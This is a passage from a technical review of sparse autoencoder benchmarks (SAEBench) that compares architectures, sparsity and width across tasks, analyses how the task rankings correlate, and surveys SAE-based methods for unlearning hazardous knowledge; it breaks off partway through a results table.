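Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries and evaluated them on the SAEBench tasks, which do not include steering. The results show which architecture is best, how sparse a dictionary should be, and how wide it should be. These three questions are easy to confuse, but two tasks can agree on one and disagree on another.

### The dictionaries

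The seven architectures are ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-anneal. P-anneal SAEs start with the ordinary ReLU penalty and gradually change it during training until it comes closer to counting active latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained each architecture on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For each model, they used three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). The full grid has 126 dictionaries per model, or 252 in all.

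Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training text cannot explain differences in score. Researchers can set L0 directly only for the TopK family. For the others, they set a penalty that affects L0 indirectly, and the resulting L0 in this suite went as high as about 1,000. Comparing two architectures "at the same L0" therefore often means comparing their curves at an L0 where neither has a trained dictionary.

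An architecture's results also depend on how it was trained. In a test release in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had relatively little feature absorption. After they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any architecture. They believe the earlier result came from a large share of latents that never fired.

The SAEBench paper gives its results as curves. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give exact scores for similar dictionaries in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of how much training data an SAE needs. As a reference, they trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored them with SAEBench's code. They used a different collection of web text from SAEBench's and trained one dictionary per setting.

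Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, provides one outside check on these numbers. It publishes SAEBench scores for dictionaries in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. One of them, on the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, has the same architecture, layer and width as one of Ghosh and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs and nearly the same L0. The two score 0.76 and 0.75 on one-latent probing, 0.37 and 0.33 on SCR, 0.06 and 0.05 on TPP, and 0.08 and 0.09 on unlearning. These scores are close, but the 0.04 difference on SCR between such similar dictionaries is a reason not to make much of small gaps.

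### Which architecture

At the largest width and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on SCR, TPP and RAVEL and had the least absorption. Their leads on SCR and absorption were large, at 30–40%. On sparse probing, the SAEBench paper puts them first, while the summary on the project's website puts them "near best".

Ghosh and colleagues' scores at this width show much the same thing. These are the dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and an L0 near 80:

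| Architecture | L0 | Probing, one latent | SCR, 20 latents | TPP, 20 latents | RAVEL | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 80 | 0.782 | 0.433 | 0.091 | 0.607 | 0.062 |
| BatchTopK | 81 | 0.731 | 0.261 | 0.019 | 0.584 | 0.168 |
| JumpReLU | 83 | 0.718 | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.582 | 0.133 |
| ReLU | 107 | 0.776 | 0.146 | 0.007 | 0.573 | 0.030 |

SCR and RAVEL rank the four in the same order, with Matryoshka first and ReLU last. The TPP ranking is the same except that BatchTopK and JumpReLU, whose scores are 0.003 apart, trade places. ReLU rises to second on probing, and Matryoshka falls to third on unlearning, where its score is little more than a third of BatchTopK's.

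Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs at two widths and two L0 values. In all four combinations, Matryoshka beat the other two on probing, SCR and TPP, and lost to both on unlearning. It led on RAVEL only in the combination shown in the table. This fits a caveat from Karvonen and colleagues that Matryoshka's advantages are clearest at the largest width and may shrink or vanish at smaller ones. They also found that Matryoshka was often no better than the others at L0 above 200.

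In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, and every other architecture beat them on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption. But ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent probing scores, and on unlearning ReLU SAEs were comparable with the rest. Ghosh and colleagues' highest probing score, 0.819, also came from a wide ReLU SAE, with an L0 of 378.

It is not obvious why ReLU comes out ahead on probing. Low absorption can't be the reason, at least as SAEBench measures it, using latents for the first letter of a word. Other latents had absorbed 44% of the first-letter information on average in that ReLU SAE, compared with 2% in the Matryoshka SAE in the table. Part of the answer may be that a classifier can use larger weights to make up for the shrunken values of ReLU latents, which damage a reconstruction. That would explain why the shrinkage doesn't hurt ReLU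 on probing, but not why ReLU comes out ahead.

The probing result also rests on small differences. SAEBench reports that probing scores fell in a narrow range and poorly separated architectures, widths and sparsities. All the SAEs clearly beat a probe on a single raw entry of the activation vector, which scores 0.65.

Karvonen and colleagues often found it difficult to tell the other five architectures apart on SAEBench, so where tasks agree about architecture, they mostly agree that Matryoshka is ahead and ReLU is behind. Reconstruction doesn't explain this agreement, because Matryoshka won on SCR and TPP but came fifth on reconstruction below an L0 of 100. The order there, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU.

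### Which sparsity

Here the tasks disagree more. In SAEBench, TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well above the 20 to 200 that researchers usually use. SCR scores were usually highest within that range. Sparse probing scores sometimes peaked at moderate L0, and automated interpretability scores tended to be better at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

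The same disagreement appears within a single architecture. Ghosh and colleagues trained six ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and L0 values from 107 to 1,924. The RAVEL score rose from 0.573 at the sparsest setting to 0.683 at the densest. The unlearning score peaked at 0.188 at an L0 of 220 and had fallen to 0.006 by an L0 of 1,332. Probing peaked at an L0 of 378. SCR stayed within 0.004 of 0.182 at every L0 except the lowest, where it dropped to 0.146. The best of the six SAEs for RAVEL has an L0 almost nine times that of the best for unlearning.

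For RAVEL there is a fairly simple explanation: poor reconstruction lowers the score, and reconstruction improves as L0 rises.

The split between SCR and TPP is more puzzling, because the two tasks choose latents with almost the same formula and both switch them off. Karvonen and colleagues call the TPP result unexpected and hypothesize that a very sparse dictionary has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes it harder to remove one concept alone. But the same difficulty should hurt SCR as well.

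Another possibility is that TPP may mostly measure how much of a class's information the chosen latents hold, and only slightly whether concepts are separate. In Neuronpedia's scores for the Gemma Scope dictionary above, switching off the 20 latents for a class lowered the accuracy of that class's probe by 0.07 and the accuracy of the other probes by only 0.01. With 500 latents off, the losses were 0.41 and 0.02. If side effects are this small in general, they have little effect on TPP scores. A higher L0 could then raise the scores simply because each latent fires more often. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, the average latent is active on 0.5% of tokens at an L0 of 80 and on 1% at an L0 of 160. Broader latents don't help SCR scores in the same way. If the latents for gender also carry information about profession, switching them off makes the classifier worse at predicting profession.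 Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Which width

Automated interpretability and reconstruction generally improved when Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. SCR got worse for most architectures, and absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. They think the cause is feature splitting, which Matryoshka's nested dictionaries help to avoid.

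The decline with width persisted for most architectures when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents from 5 to 500. They checked this because a fixed number of latents is a smaller share of a wider dictionary, so the test intervenes less in it. For example, 20 latents are 0.5% of a dictionary of 4,096 but 0.03% of one of 65,536.

More training data seems to have made wide BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries worse at SCR, which counts against another objection, that the wide dictionaries may have been undertrained because every width got the same amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same designs on 5 million and 500 million tokens. For dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 near 80, the larger amount of data lowered SCR from 0.330 to 0.261 for BatchTopK and from 0.369 to 0.255 for JumpReLU. The Matryoshka score rose slightly, from 0.399 to 0.433.

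The two studies conflict on whether SCR scores improve with dictionary width. In SAEBench, the scores of Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In Ghosh and colleagues' results they fell, from 0.459 to 0.433 for Matryoshka at an L0 of 80 and from 0.442 to 0.352 at an L0 of 160. The conflict might be due to the difference in training text, or to chance. Matryoshka has a large lead on SCR in both studies, but whether it also benefits from greater width is unsettled.

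Wider dictionaries do better on some tasks and worse on others. Ghosh and colleagues' matched dictionaries allow six comparisons between about 16,000 and 65,000 latents: three architectures, each at two L0 values. In all six, the wider dictionary scored lower on SCR and TPP and higher on unlearning. It scored lower on probing in five, and higher on RAVEL in five with one tie. This roughly fits the task designs, since splitting hurts probing, SCR and TPP more than RAVEL. Unlearning also uses few latents, but narrow latents are more likely to pass its filter on Wikipedia text.

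### How similar the rankings are

The next table compares the three choices, using the 12 BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on the full data. It omits the ReLU SAEs because their L0 values at the larger width do not match the others'.

| Task | Best architecture | Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 | Going from 16,000 to 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Matryoshka | Lower in 6 of 6 | Lower in 5 of 6 |
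| SCR | Matryoshka | Lower in 5, same in 1 | Lower in 6 of 6 |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Higher in 6 of 6 | Lower in 6 of 6 |
| RAVEL | Varies | Higher in 6 of 6 | Higher in 5, same in 1 |
| Unlearning | BatchTopK or JumpReLU | Lower in 5 of 6 | Higher in 6 of 6 |

Probing and SCR do best with the same architecture, width and L0. SCR and TPP do best with the same architecture and width but not the same L0. TPP and unlearning are opposed on all three, so almost any change that improved one made the other worse.

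Ghosh and colleagues did not correlate the tasks, but their scores make it possible. Ranking the 12 dictionaries on each task gives these values of Spearman's rho:

| | SCR | TPP | RAVEL | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.82 | 0.46 | −0.45 | −0.52 |
| SCR | | 0.61 | −0.32 | −0.73 |
| TPP | | | 0.30 | −0.87 |
| RAVEL | | | | 0.02 |

If two rankings of 12 dictionaries are unrelated, their rho has a standard deviation of 0.30. The uncertainty here is larger because these 12 are variations on three designs. The values near zero could easily change sign with a different set of dictionaries. The positive correlation between probing and SCR and the negative correlation between TPP and unlearning are harder to attribute to chance.

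Most of the positive agreement between tasks depends on including the Matryoshka dictionaries. Among the eight BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries alone, rho drops from 0.82 to 0.38 between probing and SCR, and from 0.61 to 0.07 between SCR and TPP. Chanin similarly found, with other sets of SAEs, that SAEBench metrics ranked SAEs consistently only when the SAEs were obviously different. The negative correlations with unlearning mostly remain without Matryoshka, with rho at −0.67 for TPP and −0.60 for SCR.

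An architecture can be good at two tasks even when the rho between them is negative. Probing and RAVEL have a rho of −0.45 largely because greater L0 and greater width both tend to raise RAVEL scores and lower probing scores. At a fixed L0 and width, Matryoshka leads on both in the table of scores above.

### The model and the layer

These results all come from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results were similar, but the patterns on SCR, TPP, probing and absorption differed substantially, and Matryoshka no longer led on SCR.

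Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model. The tests depend on the model representing professions, gender and spelling robustly, and one with 160 million parameters may not. Ghosh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents scored between 0.10 and 0.14 on SCR in Pythia-160M and between 0.21 and 0.28 in Gemma 2 2B. When all the scores are as low as those in Pythia-160M, a better dictionary has less room to stand out. Karvonen and colleagues based their main conclusions on the larger model for this reason. But Gemma 2 2B is also small by current standards, and the rankings could change again in a larger model.

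Scores also depend on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents, from three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Wider dictionaries again did better on reconstruction and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Probing scores were higher at later layers. Unlearning scores were highest at earlier layers and close to zero at the last layer tested in each model, at every width.

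Two dictionaries from Gemma 2 9B show that changing the layer can raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others. Both have 16,384 latents and similar L0 values (105 and 118). Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* gives the scores for layer 9, and *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* gives those for layer 31. From layer 9 to layer 31, SCR rises from 0.31 to 0.47 and TPP from 0.11 to 0.18, while unlearning falls from 0.29 to 0.00. One-latent probing barely changes, from 0.81 to 0.80, so this pair does not show the general rise at later layers. Which layer scores higher on SCR also depends on how many latents the test switches off. Layer 31 scores higher with 20, but layer 9 scores higher with 500, by 0.49 to 0.40.

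Unlearning may drop because the model has already retrieved the fact needed to answer a question by layer 31 of 42, leaving little for the intervention to block. Some of the drop could also come from the test itself. SAEBench sets biology latents to the same fixed values, from −25 to −200, at every layer, although activation vectors grow from an average length of 124 at layer 9 to 444 at layer 31. If a latent's direction has length 1, the strongest setting adds a vector about 1.6 times as long as the average activation at layer 9, but less than half as long at layer 31. A fair comparison of layers would scale the intervention to the length of the activations, as the steering tests do.

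### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues decided not to combine the task scores into one number, mainly because people want different things from a dictionary. Someone who reads through latents by hand needs them to be interpretable, while someone who runs a model on the dictionary's output needs good reconstruction. The scores also differ in scale and noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

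Two of Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries have the same average score, 0.386, but do well on different tasks. Both have about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 160 and 170. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries score, respectively, 0.709 and 0.753 on probing, 0.231 and 0.352 on SCR, 0.053 and 0.151 on TPP, 0.630 and 0.624 on RAVEL, and 0.308 and 0.051 on unlearning. JumpReLU's score is six times Matryoshka's on unlearning, and Matryoshka's is almost three times JumpReLU's on TPP. A plain average also gives more influence to tasks whose scores vary more. Among the four dictionaries in the earlier table, scores have a range of 0.29 on SCR and 0.03 on RAVEL, so SCR would largely decide their order.

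Putting all the tasks on a common scale would fix the unequal ranges, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give unlearning relative to TPP. The tasks that use labelled concepts also test only a fraction of each dictionary's latents, so even a carefully weighted total would not evaluate most of them.

Karvonen and colleagues suggested a default even though they refused to compute a total. In the test release, they had found no combination of width and sparsity that did well on everything. After adding Matryoshka SAEs, they wrote that a large one with an L0 of 50 to 150 "may offer strong performance across a range of tasks". Ghosh and colleagues' scores support that advice for probing, SCR and TPP but contradict it for unlearning. On that task, the wide Matryoshka SAE scored lower than BatchTopK and JumpReLU at both L0 values tested in that range or just above it.

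## What drives each score across 246 dictionaries, and why unlearning differs

Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that dictionaries that score well on unlearning tend to score worse on several other tasks, but their 12 dictionaries are too few and too similar to show why. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used 246 of the dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. They correlated each task's scores with general properties of the dictionary, such as how well it reconstructs activations, rather than with other tasks' scores. Two tasks that depend on the same property in opposite ways should rank dictionaries differently, and for RAVEL and unlearning the correlations are strong enough to put limits on how much the rankings differ.

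### Five requirements for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang derive five requirements for dictionaries from what people use them for. Someone who explains a model's output by listing the latents that contributed to it needs those latents to match concepts. Zhang and Wang could compare three of the requirements with task scores by using a stand-in.

| Requirement | Meaning | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two latents stand for the same concept | Few latents with nearly the same decoder direction |
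| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | Reconstruction score |
| Monosemanticity | No latent stands for two concepts | SAEBench's automated interpretability score |
| No dead units | Every latent fires at least sometimes | None |
| Per-input sparsity | Few latents fire at once | None |

Together, the requirements other than sparsity describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, which is possible only if the dictionary is about the right size. A dictionary with too few latents must omit or merge concepts, and in one with too many, some latents never fire or duplicate others. Sparsity is required so that people can use the explanations, since even a perfectly matched dictionary could activate a thousand latents on one token.

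The stand-ins are rough. Zhang and Wang checked the stand-in for redundancy on 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 dictionaries. The similarity of the latents' directions correlated only moderately with the similarity of their written descriptions (rho = 0.42).

The interpretability score gives every latent equal weight, although some contribute far more than others. In the median dictionary of the 600 or more that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation. Zhang and Wang also devised a test in which a language model reads a latent's description and ranks three passages by how strongly the latent fires on them. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. An equally weighted average therefore makes a dictionary look slightly more interpretable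 than the latents that contribute most to it. The correlations with the tasks use SAEBench's equally weighted score.

### Which properties go with which score

The 246 dictionaries cover Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M at all three widths. SAEBench has 126 Gemma dictionaries, and Zhang and Wang used only these for RAVEL and unlearning because Pythia-160M is too small to recall attributes reliably and has no instruction-tuned version.

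When they expected dictionaries to need two properties to do well on a task, they built a joint score. They ranked the dictionaries on each property and multiplied the two ranks. They ranked within each combination of model and width so that width alone couldn't raise a dictionary's score. For example, in a group of 42 dictionaries where 42 is the best rank, a dictionary that ranks 40 on one property and 5 on the other gets 200, while one that ranks 20 on both gets 400, so the joint score is high only if both properties are. They then pooled the groups and computed Spearman's rho between the joint score and the task score.

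| Task | Property | Rho | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Reconstruction and interpretability jointly | 0.258 | Both |
| SCR | Reconstruction and interpretability jointly | 0.459 | Both |
| TPP | Reconstruction | 0.768 | Both |
| RAVEL | Reconstruction | 0.971 | Gemma |
| Unlearning | Reconstruction | −0.562 | Gemma |
| Unlearning | Interpretability | 0.494 | Gemma |

Non-redundancy had no significant correlation with unlearning.

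RAVEL's rho is so high that it ranks the dictionaries in almost the same order as reconstruction does. SAEBench's version of RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so poor reconstruction can lower the score directly, which helps explain the similarity.

Zhang and Wang expected both RAVEL and TPP to reward non-redundancy and interpretability. They explain the results on both tasks by saying that a dictionary has to capture a concept before anyone can test whether it captures that concept separately from others. This explanation fits RAVEL well but TPP less well, because Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in TPP, so whatever the dictionary fails to capture stays in the activation and does no direct harm. Matryoshka SAEs also led on TPP while ranking fifth of seven on reconstruction at low L0. Among dictionaries of similar sparsity, then, reconstruction does not seem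 to produce high TPP scores.

Zhang and Wang also broke the TPP and RAVEL results down by width. "Joint" means non-redundancy and interpretability together, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant joint correlation. All of the correlations with reconstruction are statistically significant.

| Width | TPP and reconstruction | TPP and joint | RAVEL and reconstruction | RAVEL and joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
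| 4,000 | 0.832 | −0.178 | 0.983 | −0.453* |
| 16,000 | 0.755 | 0.152 | 0.975 | −0.332* |
| 65,000 | 0.711 | 0.231* | 0.955 | −0.187 |

They interpret this as a bottleneck that eases with width. In small dictionaries, poor reconstruction would hide the properties the tasks were meant to test, which would begin to show in larger ones. The joint correlations do move in that direction, but reconstruction's own correlations hardly fall, and a rho of 0.231 means that the two rankings share only about 5% of their variation. If the bottleneck is easing, much of it remains at 65,000 latents.

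Another problem with the joint correlations for probing and SCR is that reconstruction and interpretability tend to rank dictionaries in opposite orders, with a rho of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among dictionaries with about 4,000 latents. If the two orders in a group of 42 were exactly opposite, the dictionaries at the extremes would get a joint score of 42 (1 × 42), and the two in the middle would get 462 (21 × 22). The joint score would measure only how close a dictionary was to the middle.

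The real orders are not exact opposites, but dictionaries in the middle of the range will tend to have a moderate L0, since raising L0 improves reconstruction and often harms interpretability. SCR scores usually peak at a moderate L0, and probing scores sometimes do. Some of the 0.459 and the 0.258 may therefore come from a preference for moderate sparsity rather than a need for both good reconstruction and interpretable latents.

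### What this implies for RAVEL and unlearning

Zhang and Wang do not report a correlation between RAVEL and unlearning, and the calculation that follows is not theirs, but their figures limit what it can be. If one task correlates with some property at *a* and another correlates with the same property at *b*, the correlation *r* between the tasks must satisfy

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

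Angles make the reason easier to see. If each list of ranks is an arrow, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. RAVEL's rho of 0.971 with reconstruction puts their arrows about 14 degrees apart, and unlearning's rho of −0.562 with reconstruction puts theirs about 124 degrees apart. The angle between RAVEL and unlearning must then be between about 110 and 138 degrees (124 ± 14), so their correlation must be between about −0.35 and −0.74, the limits that the formula gives directly.

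RAVEL and unlearning must therefore have a rho between −0.74 and −0.35 across these dictionaries. The formula holds for Spearman's rho because rho is an ordinary correlation between ranks. It also requires both figures to come from the same dictionaries, and both come from SAEBench's Gemma set. If a few dictionaries have a score on only one of the tasks, the limits shift slightly. The negative rho means the two tasks disagree, because higher is better on both (a higher unlearning score means more forgetting).

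Few other pairs allow such a conclusion, because the formula determines the sign of a correlation only if $a^2 + b^2$ is greater than 1. Probing and SCR correlate with the same joint score at 0.258 and 0.459, so their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.74 to 0.98, including zero.

TPP is an intermediate case. Its 0.768 includes the Pythia dictionaries, so strictly speaking, it can't be used in the same calculation as RAVEL's figure. If the value for Gemma alone is similar, the correlation would be between 0.59 and 0.90 for TPP and RAVEL, and between −0.96 and 0.10 for TPP and unlearning.

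### Does sparsity explain it?

Zhang and Wang think the negative correlation between reconstruction and unlearning is probably not causal. They think unlearning depends on interpretability, and dictionaries with interpretable latents happen to reconstruct badly. But if this were the only link, the correlation between reconstruction and unlearning would be roughly −0.33, the product of interpretability's correlations with unlearning (0.494) and reconstruction (−0.66). Even if reconstruction and interpretability ranked the dictionaries in exactly opposite orders, the result would be −0.494, still weaker than the actual −0.562. Their explanation could still be right if the automated interpretability score is a noisy measure of what unlearning depends on, because noise would have shrunk the 0.494. Otherwise, something else must also link reconstruction to unlearning.

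L0 is the obvious candidate to explain why unlearning differs. Ranking within model and width controls for those two choices but not for L0, and SAEBench's L0 targets run from 20 to 640 for every architecture and width. If L0 had a rho of 0.9 with RAVEL and −0.6 with unlearning (invented figures), L0 alone would produce a correlation of −0.54 between the two tasks, near the middle of the range those two values allow.

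Ghosh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. As the L0 of their ReLU dictionaries increased, RAVEL scores rose, while unlearning scores peaked early and then fell almost to zero. In their other 12 dictionaries, L0 only doubles, from about 80 to 160, and the rho between RAVEL and unlearning scores is 0.02. Width probably helps offset the disagreement in those 12, since both scores tend to be higher in wider dictionaries. In SAEBench's set, where L0 varies at least 32-fold, the effect of L0 could easily outweigh that of width. With only 12 dictionaries, though, a rho of 0.02 can't be reliably distinguished from −0.35.

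SAEBench's limit on how often a biology latent may fire on Wikipedia text, 1% or 0.1% of tokens, gives a plausible reason why a high L0 would hurt unlearning. The average firing rate in a dictionary is simply L0 divided by width:

| Width | L0 of 20 | L0 of 80 | L0 of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.49% | 1.95% | 15.6% |
| 65,536 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.98% |

Many latents fire less often than average, so even a dense dictionary will have some that pass. But it will have fewer of them, and the best biology latent may not be among them. The latents that pass may also fire more often on harmless text than those that pass in a sparse dictionary. Each time they fire, a large negative value is injected, which makes it harder to keep MMLU accuracy above the limit.

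Differences in how often latents fire could also produce the positive correlation between unlearning and interpretability. SAEBench's interpretability test uses passages of 128 tokens. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on 0.03% of tokens would appear in about 4% of random passages, and one that fires on 1% would appear in about 72%. Firings tend to cluster, so the real figure for the common latent is lower, but its description still has to cover many weak and miscellaneous firings. Rare latents would then do better on both tests, even if interpretability itself doesn't help remove knowledge.

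A test of this would rank the dictionaries within groups of equal width and similar L0, then pool the groups. If the correlation between reconstruction and unlearning disappeared, sparsity would be the cause. If it stayed negative, dictionaries that pack more information into the same number of active latents would be worse for unlearning. If it turned positive, good reconstruction would help with unlearning, and the differences in L0 would have been hiding the benefit.

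Nobody seems to have published this comparison. In Ghosh and colleagues' panel, the answer depends on which dictionaries are compared. At 65,000 latents and an L0 near 80, Matryoshka scored higher than JumpReLU on RAVEL but lower on unlearning. At an L0 near 160, JumpReLU scored higher on both.

Zhang and Wang acknowledge that unmatched sparsity can mislead. In most of the real models' dictionaries, the latents that contribute most were less interpretable than the others, but JumpReLU showed no significant gap. On artificial data, where sparsity was controlled, all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries showed a significant gap. They attribute the difference to L0, which had a median of 691 for JumpReLU at SAEBench's default settings, and say that matching L0 across architectures could reverse some of their findings. Unmatched L0 could also distort their correlations with the SAEBench tasks.

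### One subject and a strict limit

Unlearning may well behave differently even at equal L0, because reconstruction and interpretability scores average over everything a dictionary represents, while the unlearning score depends only on hazardous biology. Zhang and Wang suggest that a global average may be a poor guide to whether a dictionary has captured this one subject.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, give a reason why the average could be a particularly poor guide to narrow subjects. They treat an activation as a sum of unrelated concepts. If concept *j* has energy $E_j$ (its average squared size) and the dictionary captures a share $C_j$ of it, the reconstruction loss is

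$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

Training therefore rewards a dictionary for capturing a concept in proportion to the concept's energy. To estimate this imbalance, Zehavi and colleagues took activations from a Qwen model that had learned facts about invented authors. They found the three directions along which ordinary text varied most, removed these from the activations for the authors the model was supposed to forget, and found the three strongest directions in what was left. The ordinary-text directions had about 329 times as much energy. At that ratio, a dictionary that captured the authors completely would lower its loss only as much as one that captured an extra 0.3% of the energy in the ordinary-text directions.

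This argument is simplified, as they acknowledge. The leftover directions don't measure only the authors, and biology is a much broader subject than a handful of people, so the imbalance in SAEBench is probably smaller. The argument also can't explain a negative correlation by itself. If reconstruction scores mostly reflect the background, they should be unrelated to unlearning, with a rho near zero rather than −0.562. The simplest combined explanation is that narrow subjects weaken any benefit from good reconstruction, and L0 then pushes the correlation below zero.

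SAEBench's rule that MMLU accuracy must stay above 99% also makes the score sensitive to small changes in accuracy. In Farrell and colleagues' work, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B answered 300 MMLU questions correctly in every ordering of the options. If SAEBench's set is about the same size, a setting that makes the model miss two questions still counts, but one that makes it miss three does not. A single extra error, on a geography question for example, could therefore change which setting determines a dictionary's score.

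Some of the biology questions do not test knowledge of biology. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option was the correct one in 42% of the WMDP-bio questions. The original Gemma 2B answered 172 of the 1,273 questions correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, and it still did so for 39 of those when given only the options. Removing the model's knowledge of biology would not necessarily change those answers. This affects every dictionary, so it mostly limits how much their scores can differ.

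### Why switching latents off is not enough

Unlearning also differs from SCR and TPP in what it does to the latents. Farrell and colleagues showed why with a single latent in Gemma 2B, number 9163, which fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One question it affects is about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, and the correct answer is A. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall once they set the latent to between −10 and −15. By about −20, the model was just as confident in C.

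In that example, zeroing the latent removed too little to matter, perhaps because other latents or the rest of the activation carried the same information. A strong push still worked, so unlearning does not require a dictionary to concentrate a concept in a few latents, as SCR and TPP do. This is a reason to expect different rankings, but not opposite ones.

It isn't clear how much the direction of the intervention matters. Setting a latent to −100 could work by moving the activation away from biology, or the latent could just detect a biology question, with any large change to the activation then stopping the model from answering. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the encoder's decisions about when to intervene but used the directions of other, randomly chosen latents. In Gemma 2 2B, unlearning became much less effective and did more damage to ordinary text prediction. In the older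 Gemma 2B, the random directions worked as well as the original ones.

The second result means that an unlearning score can sometimes depend almost entirely on when latents fire. The automated interpretability score measures only when they fire, while reconstruction also depends on the decoder. This would help explain why unlearning correlates positively with automated interpretability but not with reconstruction. But it can be only part of the explanation, because SAEBench uses Gemma 2 2B, where the decoder directions did matter.

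### Unlearning methods since 2024

Farrell and colleagues also compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of a model's weights to push its activations on hazardous text in a random direction while holding its activations on ordinary text in place. On Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents, the two methods reached similar levels of forgetting. The dictionary method hurt performance on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it appeared to hurt prediction of ordinary web text less. They concluded in October 2024 that either the dictionaries or the way of intervening would have to improve before dictionaries could compete with fine-tuning.

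The way of intervening improved first. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used an existing Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B and changed the rule for when and how to clamp. One version, Clamp Prime, ignores very weak firings. The other, Refusal Clamp, uses biology latents only as a trigger: when one fires, it sets a different latent, which an automatic description had linked to refusals, to a large negative value. These are the best settings they found for each method, where guessing would score 0.25:

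| Method | Accuracy on hazardous biology | Accuracy on MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.586 | 0.571 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 |
| Clamp Prime | 0.299 | 0.552 |
| Refusal Clamp | 0.272 | 0.535 |

Both versions remove slightly more of the targeted knowledge than RMU, but also more general knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a single measure, on which Refusal Clamp scores slightly above RMU and Clamp Prime slightly below. They acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method on subjects close to biology, because they chose latents by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology but trained RMU with Wikipedia text as the harmless material. SAEBench's limit on side effects would probably rule out both of their settings, since MMLU accuracy falls by 3% and 6% of its original value. A dictionary can therefore look competitive or useless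 for unlearning depending on how large a side effect the test allows.

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues use a dictionary's latents to guide changes to the model's weights. The clamping methods leave the weights unchanged, so the knowledge stays in the model, which can use it again as soon as someone removes the intervention.

Zehavi and colleagues changed the dictionary instead. Their method, SCALPEL, trains an SAE specifically on what the model should forget, here individual authors from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented writers. They first reword each text about an author in several ways. Some latents are trained to represent what all kinds of text have in common. For the others, training adds a contrastive term that rewards similar latent values on rewordings about the same author and different values on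 text the model should remember. They then keep the latents whose average activity on an author is high relative to the background, and subtract those latents' contributions from the activation.

SCALPEL did substantially better than interventions with a standard SAE on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and about as well as RMU. Zehavi and colleagues also tried feeding the model a standard SAE's full reconstruction. This harmed its performance on material it was supposed to retain even before they removed any latents, so they edit the original activation instead, as SAEBench does for unlearning. Their results suggest that a dictionary works well for unlearning one author if it is selective for that author. It could be highly selective and still be mediocre as a general description of the model.

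Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, go furthest in using latents as an alarm. Their method, ARIA, never edits an activation. It records how often and how strongly latents fire while the model writes, and a linear classifier uses these figures to decide whether the model is dealing with the forbidden subject. If it is, the answer becomes "I don't know." They tested it on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP:

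| Model | Method | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 32.8% | – |
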